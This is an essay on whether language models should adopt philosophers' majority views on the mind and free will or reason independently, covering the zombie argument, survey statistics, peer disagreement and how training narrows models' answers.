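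About one philosopher in six rejects the first premise. If functionalism is true, for example, a physical duplicate of someone in pain must be in pain too, so the description of a zombie contradicts itself. The contradiction may not be obvious, just as people can think they are conceiving of a largest prime number until they see Euclid's proof that there isn't one. A model therefore has to judge whether the idea of a zombie contains a contradiction that nobody has found.

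The most popular reply rejects the second premise. People once found it easy to conceive of water that wasn't H₂O, yet water is H₂O and could not have been anything else. Perhaps pain is a brain process in the same way, and a zombie only seems possible. Dualists answer, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that someone who tries to imagine water without H₂O is really imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. They argue that the same explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain.

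Physicalists can reply that people have two ways of thinking about the same brain state: in the terms of neuroscience, or from the inside, by having it. The two concepts are so different that no amount of reasoning leads from one to the other. Chalmers objects that the inner concepts need explaining too. If a physical duplicate of a person could lack them, they are as mysterious as experience. If a physical duplicate must have them, then zombies have them too, and the concepts can't explain the knowledge of their own experience that people have and zombies lack. Many physicalists reject the last step because they doubt that an imaginary zombie's knowledge tells us much about ours.

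To judge the argument, a model has to decide how strongly the failure to find a contradiction suggests that there is none, and whether pain is enough like water for the comparison to hold. It also has to decide how much the success of physical explanation elsewhere counts against the argument as a whole. A physicalist may reasonably start from confidence that the mind is physical and conclude that one of the premises must be false.

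Probabilities make it easier to see whether a model has done this consistently. Suppose it assigns 80% to zombies being conceivable, 60% to their being possible if they are conceivable, and 95% to physicalism being false if they are possible. The chance that the whole argument succeeds is 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.95, or about 46%, so the model must give physicalism no more than 54%. If it gives the user a figure of 85%, it has contradicted itself. It could fix this by lowering its probability for the second premise, but it would have to disclose the change and preferably explain it. A developer can run this check without knowing whether physicalism is true.

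Habits from training could easily replace these judgements. A model whose developers rewarded balanced replies might choose "conceivable but not possible" only because it is the middle answer of three and sounds moderate.

Models, like students, can also repeat that conceivability doesn't guarantee possibility. This is a fair objection to the zombie argument, but it only shows that zombies *might* be impossible. Concluding that they *are* impossible requires a further reason, such as evidence that pain is identical to a brain process. A model that draws this conclusion without such a reason has probably repeated a familiar reply without understanding it.

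The first premise is harder for a model to test than for a human. A human reader can attend to a headache and ask whether the neuroscience of headaches leaves anything out. A model has read many people's reports of doing this, but it may have no experience of its own to check them against. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog takes seriously the possibility that only a conscious being can solve some problems about consciousness. The essay replies that models trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions, and that people could build conscious AIs if those intuitions weren't enough. The first reply is sensible, but a model without experience would then be relying on testimony for this premise, however independently it reasoned about the rest.

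### What "independent" can mean

Teachers, books and colleagues shape every philosopher's sense of what makes an argument good, but we don't conclude that philosophers can't think for themselves. Likewise, the fact that a model was trained isn't enough to show that it can't think for itself.

Whether a model has reached its own conclusion depends on whether its reasons led it there. *Six Roles for Inclination* distinguishes what causes a person to change her mind from what justifies the change. Ash solves a logic problem and then sees that her more reliable teammate Violet has a different answer. If Ash checks her working, finds a mistake and corrects it, her new answer is her own, even though Violet's disagreement prompted her to look. If she finds no mistake and adopts Violet's answer anyway, she is deferring. Similarly, training might have taught a model to notice unsupported steps, so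 that its verdict on philosophical zombies depends on the steps it notices. Or training might have fixed the verdict, and the model composes reasons to fit it whenever a user asks.

However, a model can't easily set aside the popularity of physicalism the way Ash can set aside Violet's answer. If physicalists wrote more of the philosophy the model learned from, and answered more of the objections, that may be part of why the model rates physicalism as more plausible. If it then adjusted its confidence to account for the survey, it would be counting the same philosophers twice.

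Four tests would help to show whether a model's reasons matter to its verdict.

The easiest test is to reword the question and see whether the model's answer changes. A researcher could drop the word "zombie" and ask about a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. The OpenAI model that changed its answer in 2022 when the question specified "philosophical" zombies would have failed, although it may have misunderstood the original wording. A stable answer is not enough to show that the model reasoned its way to it, because a memorised answer would also stay the same.

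A more revealing test is to weaken a premise. The researcher could replace the second premise with the claim that conceivable things are *sometimes* possible. The argument would then no longer show that physicalism is false, so the model should rate it as much weaker. In the example with probabilities, cutting confidence in the second premise from 60% to 30% cuts the chance that the argument succeeds from 46% to 23%. The model's overall view of physicalism might change less, since it may rest on other reasons, so the researcher should ask about the argument separately. The researcher should also make some irrelevant changes, which ought to have no effect.

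The third test changes only the philosopher's name. A model should give an argument the same rating whether the prompt attributes it to Chalmers or to a second-year student. A famous author may be some evidence that an argument is sound, so the name could properly affect the model's overall confidence, but it shouldn't affect the model's account of where the reasoning succeeds or fails. The researcher would need newly written arguments, because a model will recognise Chalmers's own arguments under any name.

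In the fourth test, the model argues for the other side before giving its verdict. Some changes of mind would be reasonable, because arguing for dualism might reveal a consideration the model had missed. But it would be a bad sign if the model favoured whichever view it had just defended, whether dualism or physicalism.

Nobody seems to have run all four tests on a question in metaphysics. The polls of models' views cover only the first test, and they do so roughly, by happening to use different wordings. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, recommends a broader kind of experiment, in which researchers let models reflect on and revise their philosophical views, and study where they end up. A model could pass all four tests and still be wrong about the mind, but passing would show that its verdict responds to arguments, which the polls can't show.

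### Whether models are good enough

Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. Although this is one reader's impression, it suggests that a model's view on physicalism is worth some interest but not much deference.

Language models have a far better record in mathematics than in philosophy, and in 2026 they proved major theorems. One might naturally expect them to make similar progress in philosophy. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a non-natural science, like mathematics, and as less unusual than philosophers tend to think.

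Metaphysical conclusions are harder to check than mathematical ones, however. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and have a computer verify every step. A computer could also verify that the conclusion of the zombie argument follows from its premises, but philosophers already accept that. They disagree about whether the premises are true, and no program can check whether conceivability is a guide to possibility.

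This also makes it hard to train models to do philosophy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and the nature of philosophy, compared the problem to the trouble that image generators once had with hands, in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* Good examples of both were scarce in the training data. But anyone can spot a hand with six fingers, and developers can photograph more hands. As one would expect, image generators have since become much better at them. Good philosophy is slower to produce and harder to recognise, and nobody can state its principles very well.

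Carlsmith is more hopeful, but he agrees that philosophy lacks feedback. Someone who forecasts next year's elections will eventually find out whether the forecast was right, but a philosopher never gets such a check. Agreement among philosophers can't provide one, because they could all be wrong. Carlsmith still expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of good philosophy, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. He also doubts that there is always a correct method for them to find. Whether an old concept still applies after science has changed may depend partly on human habits of using it. If he is right, and if consciousness is such a concept, then reasoning well about the mind would depend less on a model learning a correct method, as in mathematics, and more on it learning how people use the concept.

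Research on AI safety offers some evidence about how models judge work that is hard to score. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test that November with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near chance.

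The comparison with philosophy is loose, because people can eventually try out a safety proposal and see whether the experts were right. A similar test on physicalism would only measure how often models agree with the philosophers who wrote the answer key. Still, the results are discouraging for independent reasoning, which depends on judging the quality of arguments when nothing else can settle the question.

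They also cast doubt on one plan to improve models. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that philosophers could grade models on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reached, until the models were better than most philosophers. Those models would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. But if models are bad at judging philosophy, each generation may pass its bad taste on to the next. Fin Moorhouse, who interviews researchers for the podcast of Forethought, the essay's publisher, also doubts that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

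Bentham's Bulldog thinks more highly of a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several advanced AIs to reason in different ways, with some trusting intuitions more and others preferring simple theories. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as physics and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best methods may differ between the two kinds of question. A strong preference for simple theories might help an AI in physics but also lead it to physicalism, which needs fewer basic ingredients than dualism. A dualist would say that physics leaves out consciousness and that the AI had learned to ignore it.

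In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Wei Dai raises a problem that would remain even if developers succeeded in training AIs to do this. He argues that philosophers disagree so much that many of their methods must be wrong, and that they disagree even more across the world's traditions. Developers seem to have to either impose their own tradition on everyone or have AIs somehow reproduce the whole range, and he finds neither acceptable. A model that reasons independently will mostly use the standards of its developers' tradition. If it states its premises and its confidence in each, a reader from another tradition can at least see where to object.

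## Whether philosophers' opinions are evidence of the truth

The fact that 52% of philosophers favour physicalism is evidence a language model should use if those philosophers are even slightly better than chance at judging such questions. Otherwise, a model that matches their views is copying an academic fashion. Bourget and Chalmers, who collected the figure, take no side. *What do philosophers believe?* (2014) mentions the argument that philosophers deserve the trust we give to scientists on evolution or the climate, because they have thought about these questions for years. Bourget and Chalmers "do not make the evidential claim" themselves, because philosophers' views arguably converge less over time than scientists' views do. They took the same position on the 2020 results.

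Chalmers developed the point in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015). He accepts that philosophers have made some progress, such as finding better arguments and drawing clearer distinctions. But they have not converged on answers to the big questions, and so have not converged on the truth. In the 2009 survey, more than 60% of philosophers favoured the same answer on only seven of the thirty questions. At least about a third of philosophers must be wrong about the mind, whichever view is correct.

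This shows that an individual philosopher is a poor guide, but a large group of poor guides can still be a very good one.

### What a vote of 900 to 556 is worth

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet described conditions under which a majority's opinion is evidence of the truth, in what we now call his jury theorem. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each has the same chance of choosing the true one, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's error makes another's no more or less likely. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority's chance approaches zero.

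In the 2020 survey, 900 philosophers favoured physicalism and 556 favoured non-physicalism. Suppose each had a 51% chance of being right. Each vote for physicalism then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, and each vote against it divides them by the same number. Physicalism has a lead of 344 votes, so if the odds start even, they end at (0.51/0.49)³⁴⁴, or about 950,000 to 1 in its favour.

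This number is not credible, because the vote doesn't fit the assumptions behind it. If 1,456 independent voters were each right 51% of the time, about 743 of them would choose the true answer, give or take 19. The actual total of 900 differs from 743 by more than eight times that margin. Philosophers must therefore be right more than 51% of the time, right less than 49% of the time, or not independent of each other.

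We can't tell from the votes alone whether philosophers do better than chance. Of those who took a side, 62% were right if physicalism is true and 38% were right if it is false, and the vote is consistent with both. If each voter's chance of being right were 49% instead of 51%, the same arithmetic would give odds of 950,000 to 1 *against* physicalism. It seems reasonable to expect people who have studied the arguments to do better than chance, but nobody can check this against the right answers, and a bias common to the whole profession could make it false.

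The assumption that philosophers err independently is the weaker one. Suppose their errors correlate at only 0.1, so that two philosophers picked at random would be both right or both wrong about 55% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from independent voters who are barely better than a coin. The standard formula for the number of independent votes that would carry the same information divides the number of voters, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1) × the correlation. Here that is 1,456 divided by 146.5, or roughly 10 votes. The lead of 344 shrinks in proportion to about 2.3, and the odds fall from 950,000 to 1 down to about 1.1 to 1. Someone who began at 50% would move to 52%.

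| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent votes | Odds on physicalism if each voter is right 51% of the time | Odds if each is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,456 | 950,000 to 1 | Over a trillion to 1 |
| 0.001 | 593 | 270 to 1 | Over a trillion to 1 |
| 0.01 | 94 | 2.4 to 1 | 7,900 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |

This adjustment is rough, and nobody knows the true correlation, but 0.1 is at least consistent with the vote. If errors were that correlated, the number of correct votes would typically vary by about 230 in either direction, so a total of 900 would not be unusual.

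At a correlation of 0.1, surveying more philosophers would hardly help, because even a million would provide only as much information as 10 independent ones. But the formula uses the average correlation over all pairs of voters, so an influence has to reach most of the profession to make the vote nearly worthless. If errors were correlated at 0.1 only between colleagues in the same department, and each department supplied five voters, the odds on physicalism would still be about 19,000 to 1.

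### Why philosophers might err together

Doctoral training is one such influence. Of the 1,245 respondents who gave the country of their doctorate, 80% earned it in the United States or the United Kingdom, where students of the philosophy of mind read much the same articles. If the best argument for dualism is missing from those articles, or nobody has thought of it yet, the same gap affects all their opinions.

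Answers to the survey varied little by region or nationality. No correlation between these and any answer was much above 0.2, and the strongest were on questions about race, not the mind. This is weak evidence of independence. It suggests that American and British philosophers don't have separate sets of views, but comparing the two groups would not reveal a bias they share.

Bourget and Chalmers describe another way for errors to spread. They suggest that whether philosophers can assert a view without arguing for it depends less on what most philosophers believe than on what most philosophers *think* most philosophers believe. Suppose that most were dualists but wrongly took their colleagues to be physicalists. They would have to defend dualism in their papers but could assume physicalism without argument. Students would learn that physicalism is the normal view, and some would later choose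 it in surveys. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers in 2009 to predict the survey's results, the predictions were typically quite inaccurate.

One reason for a model to tell users what share of philosophers holds each view is that this would correct some of these mistakes, whereas assuming physicalism would add to them.

Religion may influence philosophers' views on free will more than their training does. In PhilPeople's figures, 53% of theists accept or lean toward libertarianism, compared with 11% of atheists. Theism and physicalism have a correlation of −0.52, one of the strongest between any two answers in the survey. The survey can't show which view came first. Some philosophers may have become theists because they already believed in an immaterial mind, but others presumably found dualism and libertarian free will natural because they grew up religious. An atheist upbringing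 could have the opposite effect. Either way, many philosophers' answers about the mind and free will depend partly on their views about God, so the 331 libertarians' answers don't amount to 331 separate assessments of the arguments about free will.

The jury theorem also gives a reason to care about the traditions that the survey left out, some of which contain a good deal of idealism. If the survey had added a hundred scholars of Indian philosophy whose errors correlated with each other at 0.1 but were independent of everyone else's, they would have added as much information as about nine independent votes. That is nearly as much as the 1,456 philosophers who took a side on the mind provided. Real traditions are less separate than this, since many scholars of Indian philosophy trained in Western departments. But a hundred people who tend to make different errors would still add far more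 information than a hundred more philosophers like those already surveyed.

A model may have an advantage here because it can draw on thinkers who died long before the 2020 survey of philosophers, including Berkeley, Hegel and, in translation, the Yogacara Buddhists. This helps only if the model judges their arguments on their merits, instead of treating them as only of historical interest because most recent philosophers do.

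### Who answered

Everything so far assumes that the respondents represent the profession. In 2009, 47% of the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers invited completed the survey, but only 23% did in 2020. Specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related fields were about one and a half times as common among the respondents as among those invited. Historians of philosophy were about a quarter less common, and specialists in non-Western and other traditions were half as common. Women were also under-represented.

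The organisers re-weighted the answers to correct for specialism and gender, which changed the results only slightly. When people who skipped the question are included, physicalism fell from 50.4% to 48.5%, and non-physicalism stayed at about 31%. Compatibilism fell by half a percentage point. Idealism rose from 6.6% to 8.0%, as expected given that it is more popular among specialists in 19th-century and continental philosophy.

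The results for the detailed question about consciousness also need to be adjusted for the volunteers who answered extra questions. If we count only people who were asked it as one of their fifty compulsory questions, and re-weight for specialism and gender, support for dualism falls from 19.4% to 15.1% and support for panpsychism rises from 6.7% to 8.0%. Only about 300 people were asked the question that way, so a change of one or two points could easily be chance.

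Re-weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. Some 5,900 of the philosophers invited in 2020, a majority, didn't complete the survey. If non-physicalists outnumbered physicalists among them by six percentage points, the physicalist lead of 344 people would disappear. Physicalists led by 20 points among respondents, so it is unlikely that the two groups differ that much. But a philosopher who thinks "physicalism or non-physicalism?" is a crude question may be less likely both to finish the survey and to be a physicalist.

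### Whether specialists know better

The philosophy of religion shows the difficulty of giving more weight to specialists. Among its specialists who took a side, 77.8% accept or lean toward theism, compared with 18.9% of all respondents. If specialists are more likely to be right, a model should tell users that God probably exists.

Few non-theists will accept that argument, and they have a good reply. People who already believe in God are more likely to specialise in the philosophy of religion, so the specialists' theism may have come before their expertise. The survey's organisers accept that there may be a case for giving specialists extra weight where specialising changes people's views, but their data don't show whether it does. Researchers could find out by asking students for their views before they choose a field and again ten years later.

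Anyone who explains away the theism of philosophers of religion has to be equally suspicious of specialists who share their own views. Specialists differ much less from other philosophers about the mind than about God. Of the philosophers of mind who took a side in 2020, 66.6% favoured physicalism, compared with 60.8% of other philosophers. The forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives a more detailed breakdown for about a hundred departments, most of them highly ranked. The percentages below leave out other answers.

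| Group | Physicalism | Non-physicalism | Dualism | Functionalism | Panpsychism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 59% | 27% | 22% | 33% | 7% |
| Philosophers of mind | 60% | 26% | 24% | 38% | 10% |
| Philosophers of cognitive science | 78% | 12% | 14% | 40% | 2% |

In these departments, philosophers of mind are almost exactly as physicalist as their colleagues. Their years of extra study seem either not to have changed their views or to have moved about as many people toward physicalism as away from it. This is some evidence against the idea that physicalism is popular only because most philosophers don't know the arguments for dualism, and equally against the idea that anyone who studies the subject properly becomes a physicalist.

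The philosophers of cognitive science, who work more closely with psychology and neuroscience, are much more physicalist. They may know evidence that others don't, or physicalists may be more drawn to the field, just as theists may be more drawn to the philosophy of religion. The panpsychism figures can't support a strong conclusion because the 10% represents nine or ten people and the 2% represents one.

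The survey had no category for specialists in free will. Philosophers of religion again stand out most. In PhilPeople's figures, 76 of 132 (58%) accept or lean toward libertarianism, compared with 242 of 1,460 other philosophers (17%). Believers often appeal to free will to explain why God allows evil. These specialists have therefore thought about it a good deal, but many also have a reason to hope it exists.

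A small change in which philosophers are polled can even reverse the majority view on the mind. *Philosophy by Democracy* reports a poll of 28 participants at an institute funded by the US National Endowment for the Humanities. Eight accepted or leaned toward materialism (roughly, physicalism) about consciousness, fifteen rejected it or leaned against it, and five were agnostic. The sample is too small to show much about the profession. But either this group or the philosophers of cognitive science could be taken as the experts on consciousness, and the majorities of the two groups disagree.

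A model can learn more from specialists by examining their arguments than by counting them. For example, it can check which of the arguments that philosophers of religion give for libertarianism about free will depend on a religious premise. If they all do, the 58% support among these specialists gives an atheist very little evidence for the view. Any argument that doesn't need such a premise deserves a reply, whatever the specialists' motives.

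### Eleven years of change

If philosophers were steadily discovering the truth about free will, we would expect their views to move in one direction. The organisers compared 2009 with 2020 using similar sets of about a hundred departments. According to PhilPeople, support for compatibilism in these departments rose from 59.1% to 62.8%, or by 3.5 points after subtracting the average change across the three listed answers. Support for libertarianism fell by about one point and for the denial of free will by about two.

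At that pace, support for compatibilism would take another 80 years to reach 90%. The rise may not be real, because two random samples of this size would typically differ by about two and a half points by chance. Support for physicalism barely changed, going from 56.5% to 57.4%.

Some philosophers answered both surveys, and their answers help to show how much of the change came from people changing their minds. Among them, physicalism fell from 61.1% to 59.3%, so its slight rise across the departments probably came from retirements, new appointments and differences in who responded. Denial of free will fell further, from 14.8% to 9.5%, but compatibilism gained only about one percentage point. Most of the rest of the change went to answers such as "undecided". These are net figures, so changes of mind in opposite directions would cancel out, but they fit the common impression that philosophers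 rarely change their minds.

Most of these philosophers had already known the main arguments for years, which could explain why their views changed little over the next eleven. They may also have become attached to positions they had defended in print. A language model has no published record to defend and can reassess dualism from scratch each time someone asks, although it may make the same mistake each time.

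### Judgements that depend on order

Philosophers' opinions are weaker evidence if irrelevant details affect them. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order in which people saw moral dilemmas. In one such dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they asked some participants to pause and consider how they might have answered if the cases had been ordered or worded differently. This did not remove the effect, even among philosophers with expertise in the area.

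The 2020 survey presented its questions in random order, so its organisers could look for the same effect. Of the philosophers who took a side, 89.2% would turn the trolley when they saw that case first, but only 77.5% when they saw the footbridge case first. The difference came mainly from people who refused to push the man and were then more likely to refuse to turn the trolley as well.

Philosophers' answers about metaphysics did much better on this test. The organisers checked in advance whether the question about the hard problem affected answers about physicalism, the one about personal identity affected answers about teleportation, and the one about consciousness affected answers about which creatures have it. None of these pairs showed a significant effect in either direction. The organisers then checked every pair of questions in the survey, making 9,900 comparisons, and found only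 two effects strong enough to stand out, both involving ethics.

A philosopher who chooses "physicalism" in a survey is probably reporting a position she settled on long ago, while the trolley cases call for a fresh judgement. But the arguments about the mind also depend on fresh judgements at some point, such as whether a zombie seems conceivable, and the order in which a philosopher first met the arguments might have shaped hers. Any such effects would roughly cancel out across the profession if half of all students read the best case for dualism first and half read the best case for physicalism first. If nearly every course begins with Descartes's dualism and then presents the objections to it, the effects would not cancel out, and no survey of the graduates could detect them.

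Whether the order of arguments affects the verdict is much easier to test on a model than on a person, because a philosopher can't forget the arguments and start again. A developer can give a model the same ten arguments in a hundred different orders, in separate conversations, and see how often its verdict changes.

### When equals disagree

Suppose two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and they have been right equally often in the past. Christensen uses this case in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) to argue that both should become much less confident. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends a similar rule, the equal weight view. Before comparing answers, neither friend had a reason to think she would be the one who was right if they disagreed. The disagreement itself doesn't give her a reason, so she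 should think her friend is equally likely to be right.

The rule seems to require a physicalist who is 80% confident to drop to about 50% when she meets an equally able dualist who puts physicalism at 20%. But Elga doesn't think philosophers must give up their views this easily. The two probably also disagree about zombies, the soul and perhaps God. She thinks he is wrong about all of these, so she has no reason to count him as equally reliable about the mind. If she sets these disputes aside, she may have too little left to judge him by. Critics can fairly complain that the dualist could dismiss her in the same way.

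This defence would be weaker for a model that leaned towards physicalism. Its answers about zombies and the soul came from the same training as its physicalism. If that training was biased, it would have biased all these answers in the same direction, so their support for one another does little to show that the model is more reliable than a dualist.

Kelly objects in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) and *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that splitting the difference ignores the arguments. Suppose the arguments make physicalism 80% likely, and the physicalist judged them correctly but the dualist didn't. On the equal weight view, both should still move to 50%. Kelly's later view is that a reasonable person should count both the arguments and the fact that an able colleague disagrees, which in this case would put her between 50% and 80%. The obvious reply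 is that the dualist also thinks he judged the arguments correctly, and neither can tell from their own point of view which of them did.

Kelly also points out that who disagrees with whom is partly an accident of history. If a tyrant killed every dualist, the remaining philosophers would all be physicalists, but the arguments for physicalism would be no better. A model that can state the case for dualism well doesn't need living dualists to supply it, although it might need them as evidence of how many able people find the case persuasive.

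The equal weight view applies to people with the same evidence and the same ability to judge it. A current model and a philosopher don't meet these conditions. The model has read more of the arguments than any living philosopher, but it is probably worse than a good philosopher at judging them. If it judged them perfectly, knowing how many philosophers hold a view would add nothing, just as a mathematician who has checked a proof doesn't need to know how many colleagues believe the theorem. The less reliable its judgement, the more it should check its conclusions against other people's opinions.

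The jury theorem gives a rough estimate of how much a survey of philosophers should change a model's view. Suppose that a model reads the arguments and puts physicalism at 30%. If philosophers are each right 51% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.1, the survey should raise that to 32%. If they are right 60% of the time, with the same correlation, it should raise it to 53%, making physicalism more likely than not. If their errors were independent, the model should abandon its own view entirely. Whether a model should match philosophers or reason independently therefore depends heavily on how often they are right and how strongly their errors correlate, and nobody has measured either. Even these estimates probably give the survey too much weight, because the model's own judgement already draws on the same philosophers.

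Philosophers also disagree about whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. In the 2020 survey, 70.2% accepted or leaned toward the view that they can, and 19.4% took the opposite view. Citing the 70.2% to settle the matter would assume that such votes are good evidence, which is the point in dispute. If the majority is right, a dualist and a physicalist may both be reasoning well, and so may two models that read the same arguments and reached opposite conclusions. Good reasoning would then not require models to agree about the mind as much as they do. If the minority is right, the arguments support exactly one level of confidence in physicalism, and models that reasoned perfectly would all agree on it, although models that all had the same bias would agree too.

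## How training shapes a model's philosophical answers

Language models may agree about the mind because they share a bias, or because their answers all reflect the better arguments. Their training offers some clues about which explanation is right. A model's training text, its post-training rewards and the way it learns to describe itself could each push its answers towards physicalism, and each would leave different evidence.

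### The text models learn from

Very little of the training text is academic philosophy. The Pile, a public collection of English text for training models, is unusual in having a published breakdown. One of its 22 parts is a set of open-access philosophy publications from PhilPapers. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives each part's share of the text a model sees in training, counting repeats. Some of the parts are listed below.

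| Source | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| General web pages | 18.11% |
| Biomedical papers and abstracts | 17.47% |
| Modern books | 12.07% |
| Web pages that Reddit users recommended | 10.01% |
| Stack Exchange (question-and-answer forums) | 5.13% |
| Books from before 1919 | 2.17% |
| English Wikipedia | 1.53% |
| Philosophy from PhilPapers | 0.38% |

The PhilPapers part of the Pile contains about 34,000 documents. The Pile gives a model 46 times as much biomedical text to train on, and this text mostly describes the mind as something that the brain produces and drugs alter. A paper on anaesthesia, for example, need not mention dualism. Training on such text could lead a model to treat physicalism as the normal assumption, even without any arguments for it.

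Other parts of the Pile probably push models away from professional philosophers' views. Books from before 1919, when idealism was respectable and belief in the soul was common, make up nearly six times as much of the text as PhilPapers does. Religious writing has no category of its own, so its share is unknown. Philosophy also appears in the books, web pages and Wikipedia, so PhilPapers' 0.38% is a minimum for philosophy's share. The Pile is older than all the models in the recent polls, and the leading developers don't publish a comparable list of their training data.

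Even a full count of the philosophical text wouldn't show how many philosophers hold each view. Suppose that 52 physicalists each publish one paper a year and 32 non-physicalists each publish two. The non-physicalists would publish more papers, 64 to 52, despite being the smaller group. A physicalist who replies to the zombie argument has to explain it first, which adds to the text from which a model can learn the case for dualism.

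If pretraining text alone produced the physicalist leaning, the model should already show it before post-training. A researcher could test this by giving a pretrained model the openings of many kinds of documents that raise the question of whether the mind is physical, and counting how often its continuations favour each view.

### What philosophers think other philosophers think

A model also learns from what people write about philosophers' opinions. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers observe that philosophers often appeal to claims about how common various views are among philosophers, for example to justify taking some views seriously and not others. If those claims are wrong, a model may repeat the error.

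In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers tested how well philosophers know their own profession with a "metasurvey" that asked them to predict the results of the main survey. The 216 participants from the survey's target departments greatly underestimated how many of their colleagues would give an answer other than the listed ones, so Bourget and Chalmers removed those answers from both the predictions and the results before comparing them.

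| View | Average guess | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| Compatibilism | 56.7% | 69.4% |
| Libertarianism about free will | 24.9% | 16.2% |
| Zombies are possible | 36.5% | 31.1% |
| Non-sceptical realism about the external world | 76.7% | 89.9% |

Across all the questions, an individual's guess was typically wrong by about 15 percentage points. On average, philosophers slightly underestimated support for their own views.

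These mistakes can't explain much of the gap between models and philosophers. Philosophers overestimated support for physicalism by only five points, but in the largest poll of models, about 91% of those that took a side chose physicalism, some 30 points more than among philosophers in 2020. Philosophers also overestimated the number of libertarians about free will, so that mistake can't explain why none of the 39 models in the same poll was a libertarian.

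Published summaries might mislead models in a cruder way, by omitting the figures. "Most philosophers are physicalists" is true whether the share is 52% or 95%, and a model trained on that sentence many times may treat the question as nearly settled. Researchers could check this by asking models to state the shares from memory. A model that put compatibilists at about 57% of those who take a side would have learned the profession's mistaken estimate, while one that gave 69% or more would probably have learned the survey result.

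Some models have clearly learned the results of the PhilPapers survey. In Opper's *Is free will real?*, a 2026 poll of four models, Claude Opus 4.7 defended compatibilism partly by calling it "the dominant view among philosophers (per the PhilPapers survey)". When a model reasons this way, its agreement with philosophers adds no evidence for compatibilism, because their opinions have already been counted.

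### How rewards turn a spread into one answer

Post-training can remove most of the variety in a model's answers, even when the people judging them disagree. Suppose 60% of these judges prefer a reply saying that the mind is physical to one saying that it isn't. The developer then builds a *reward model*, a program that scores replies to predict such preferences. By the usual formula, the physicalist reply should score higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

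Next, the developer adjusts the language model to earn the highest average score. If the other reply scores zero and the model gives the physicalist one with probability *p*, its average score is 0.41 × *p*. This is highest when *p* is 100%, so the model scores best by never giving the answer that 40% of the judges preferred. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves more generally that maximising reward without any restraint leaves only the majority opinion.

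In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. With a penalty of strength β, training multiplies the model's original odds of giving the physicalist reply by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). The table shows the result for a model that gave the physicalist reply 60% of the time before training.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Physicalist replies after training |
|---|---|
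| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 99% |
| No penalty | 100% |

The model matched its judges exactly before this training, and every version of the training makes it match them less well. *On the Algorithmic Bias* describes a different penalty that would make a model's answers follow the judges' preferences. This would preserve the spread of opinion among the judges, but they are rarely philosophers.

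Comparisons of real models before and after post-training show the same narrowing. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested the pretrained and post-trained versions of three open models on 59 economic questions from an American opinion survey. The models answered in their own words as if they were members of the public, or of groups such as Republicans or Protestants. On average, the pretrained models' answers overlapped 73 to 75% with people's real answers, compared with 54 to 63% for the post-trained versions.

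Giving each of the four possible answers an equal share would score 73%, so the pretrained models' figures are not impressive in themselves. But those models also reproduced much of the pattern of which groups disagree with which, which equal shares can't do. The post-trained models made the differences between groups about twice as large as they really are, much like the models that imitated individual philosophers. Post-training had not erased their knowledge of public opinion, though. In two of the three pairs, the post-trained version stated the percentages more accurately when asked for them.

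Developers probably include few examples about zombies or souls in post-training, so it matters whether a slant can spread from one set of questions to another. For a controlled test in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They then trained three small pretrained models on sets of examples in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

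Every training method exaggerated the imbalance on the questions that the training covered. The exaggeration remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities instead of only each model's most likely answer, which can exaggerate an imbalance by itself because a 60% chance counts as a full vote. On questions the training had not covered, the models still moved towards the group that supplied more of the examples, though by less.

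The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Many current models do this, so their philosophical answers might be less exaggerated. However, reasoning only brought the models' answers closer to the mixture in their training examples. If nearly all of those examples favour physicalism, a model that matches them will still give physicalist answers nearly all of the time.

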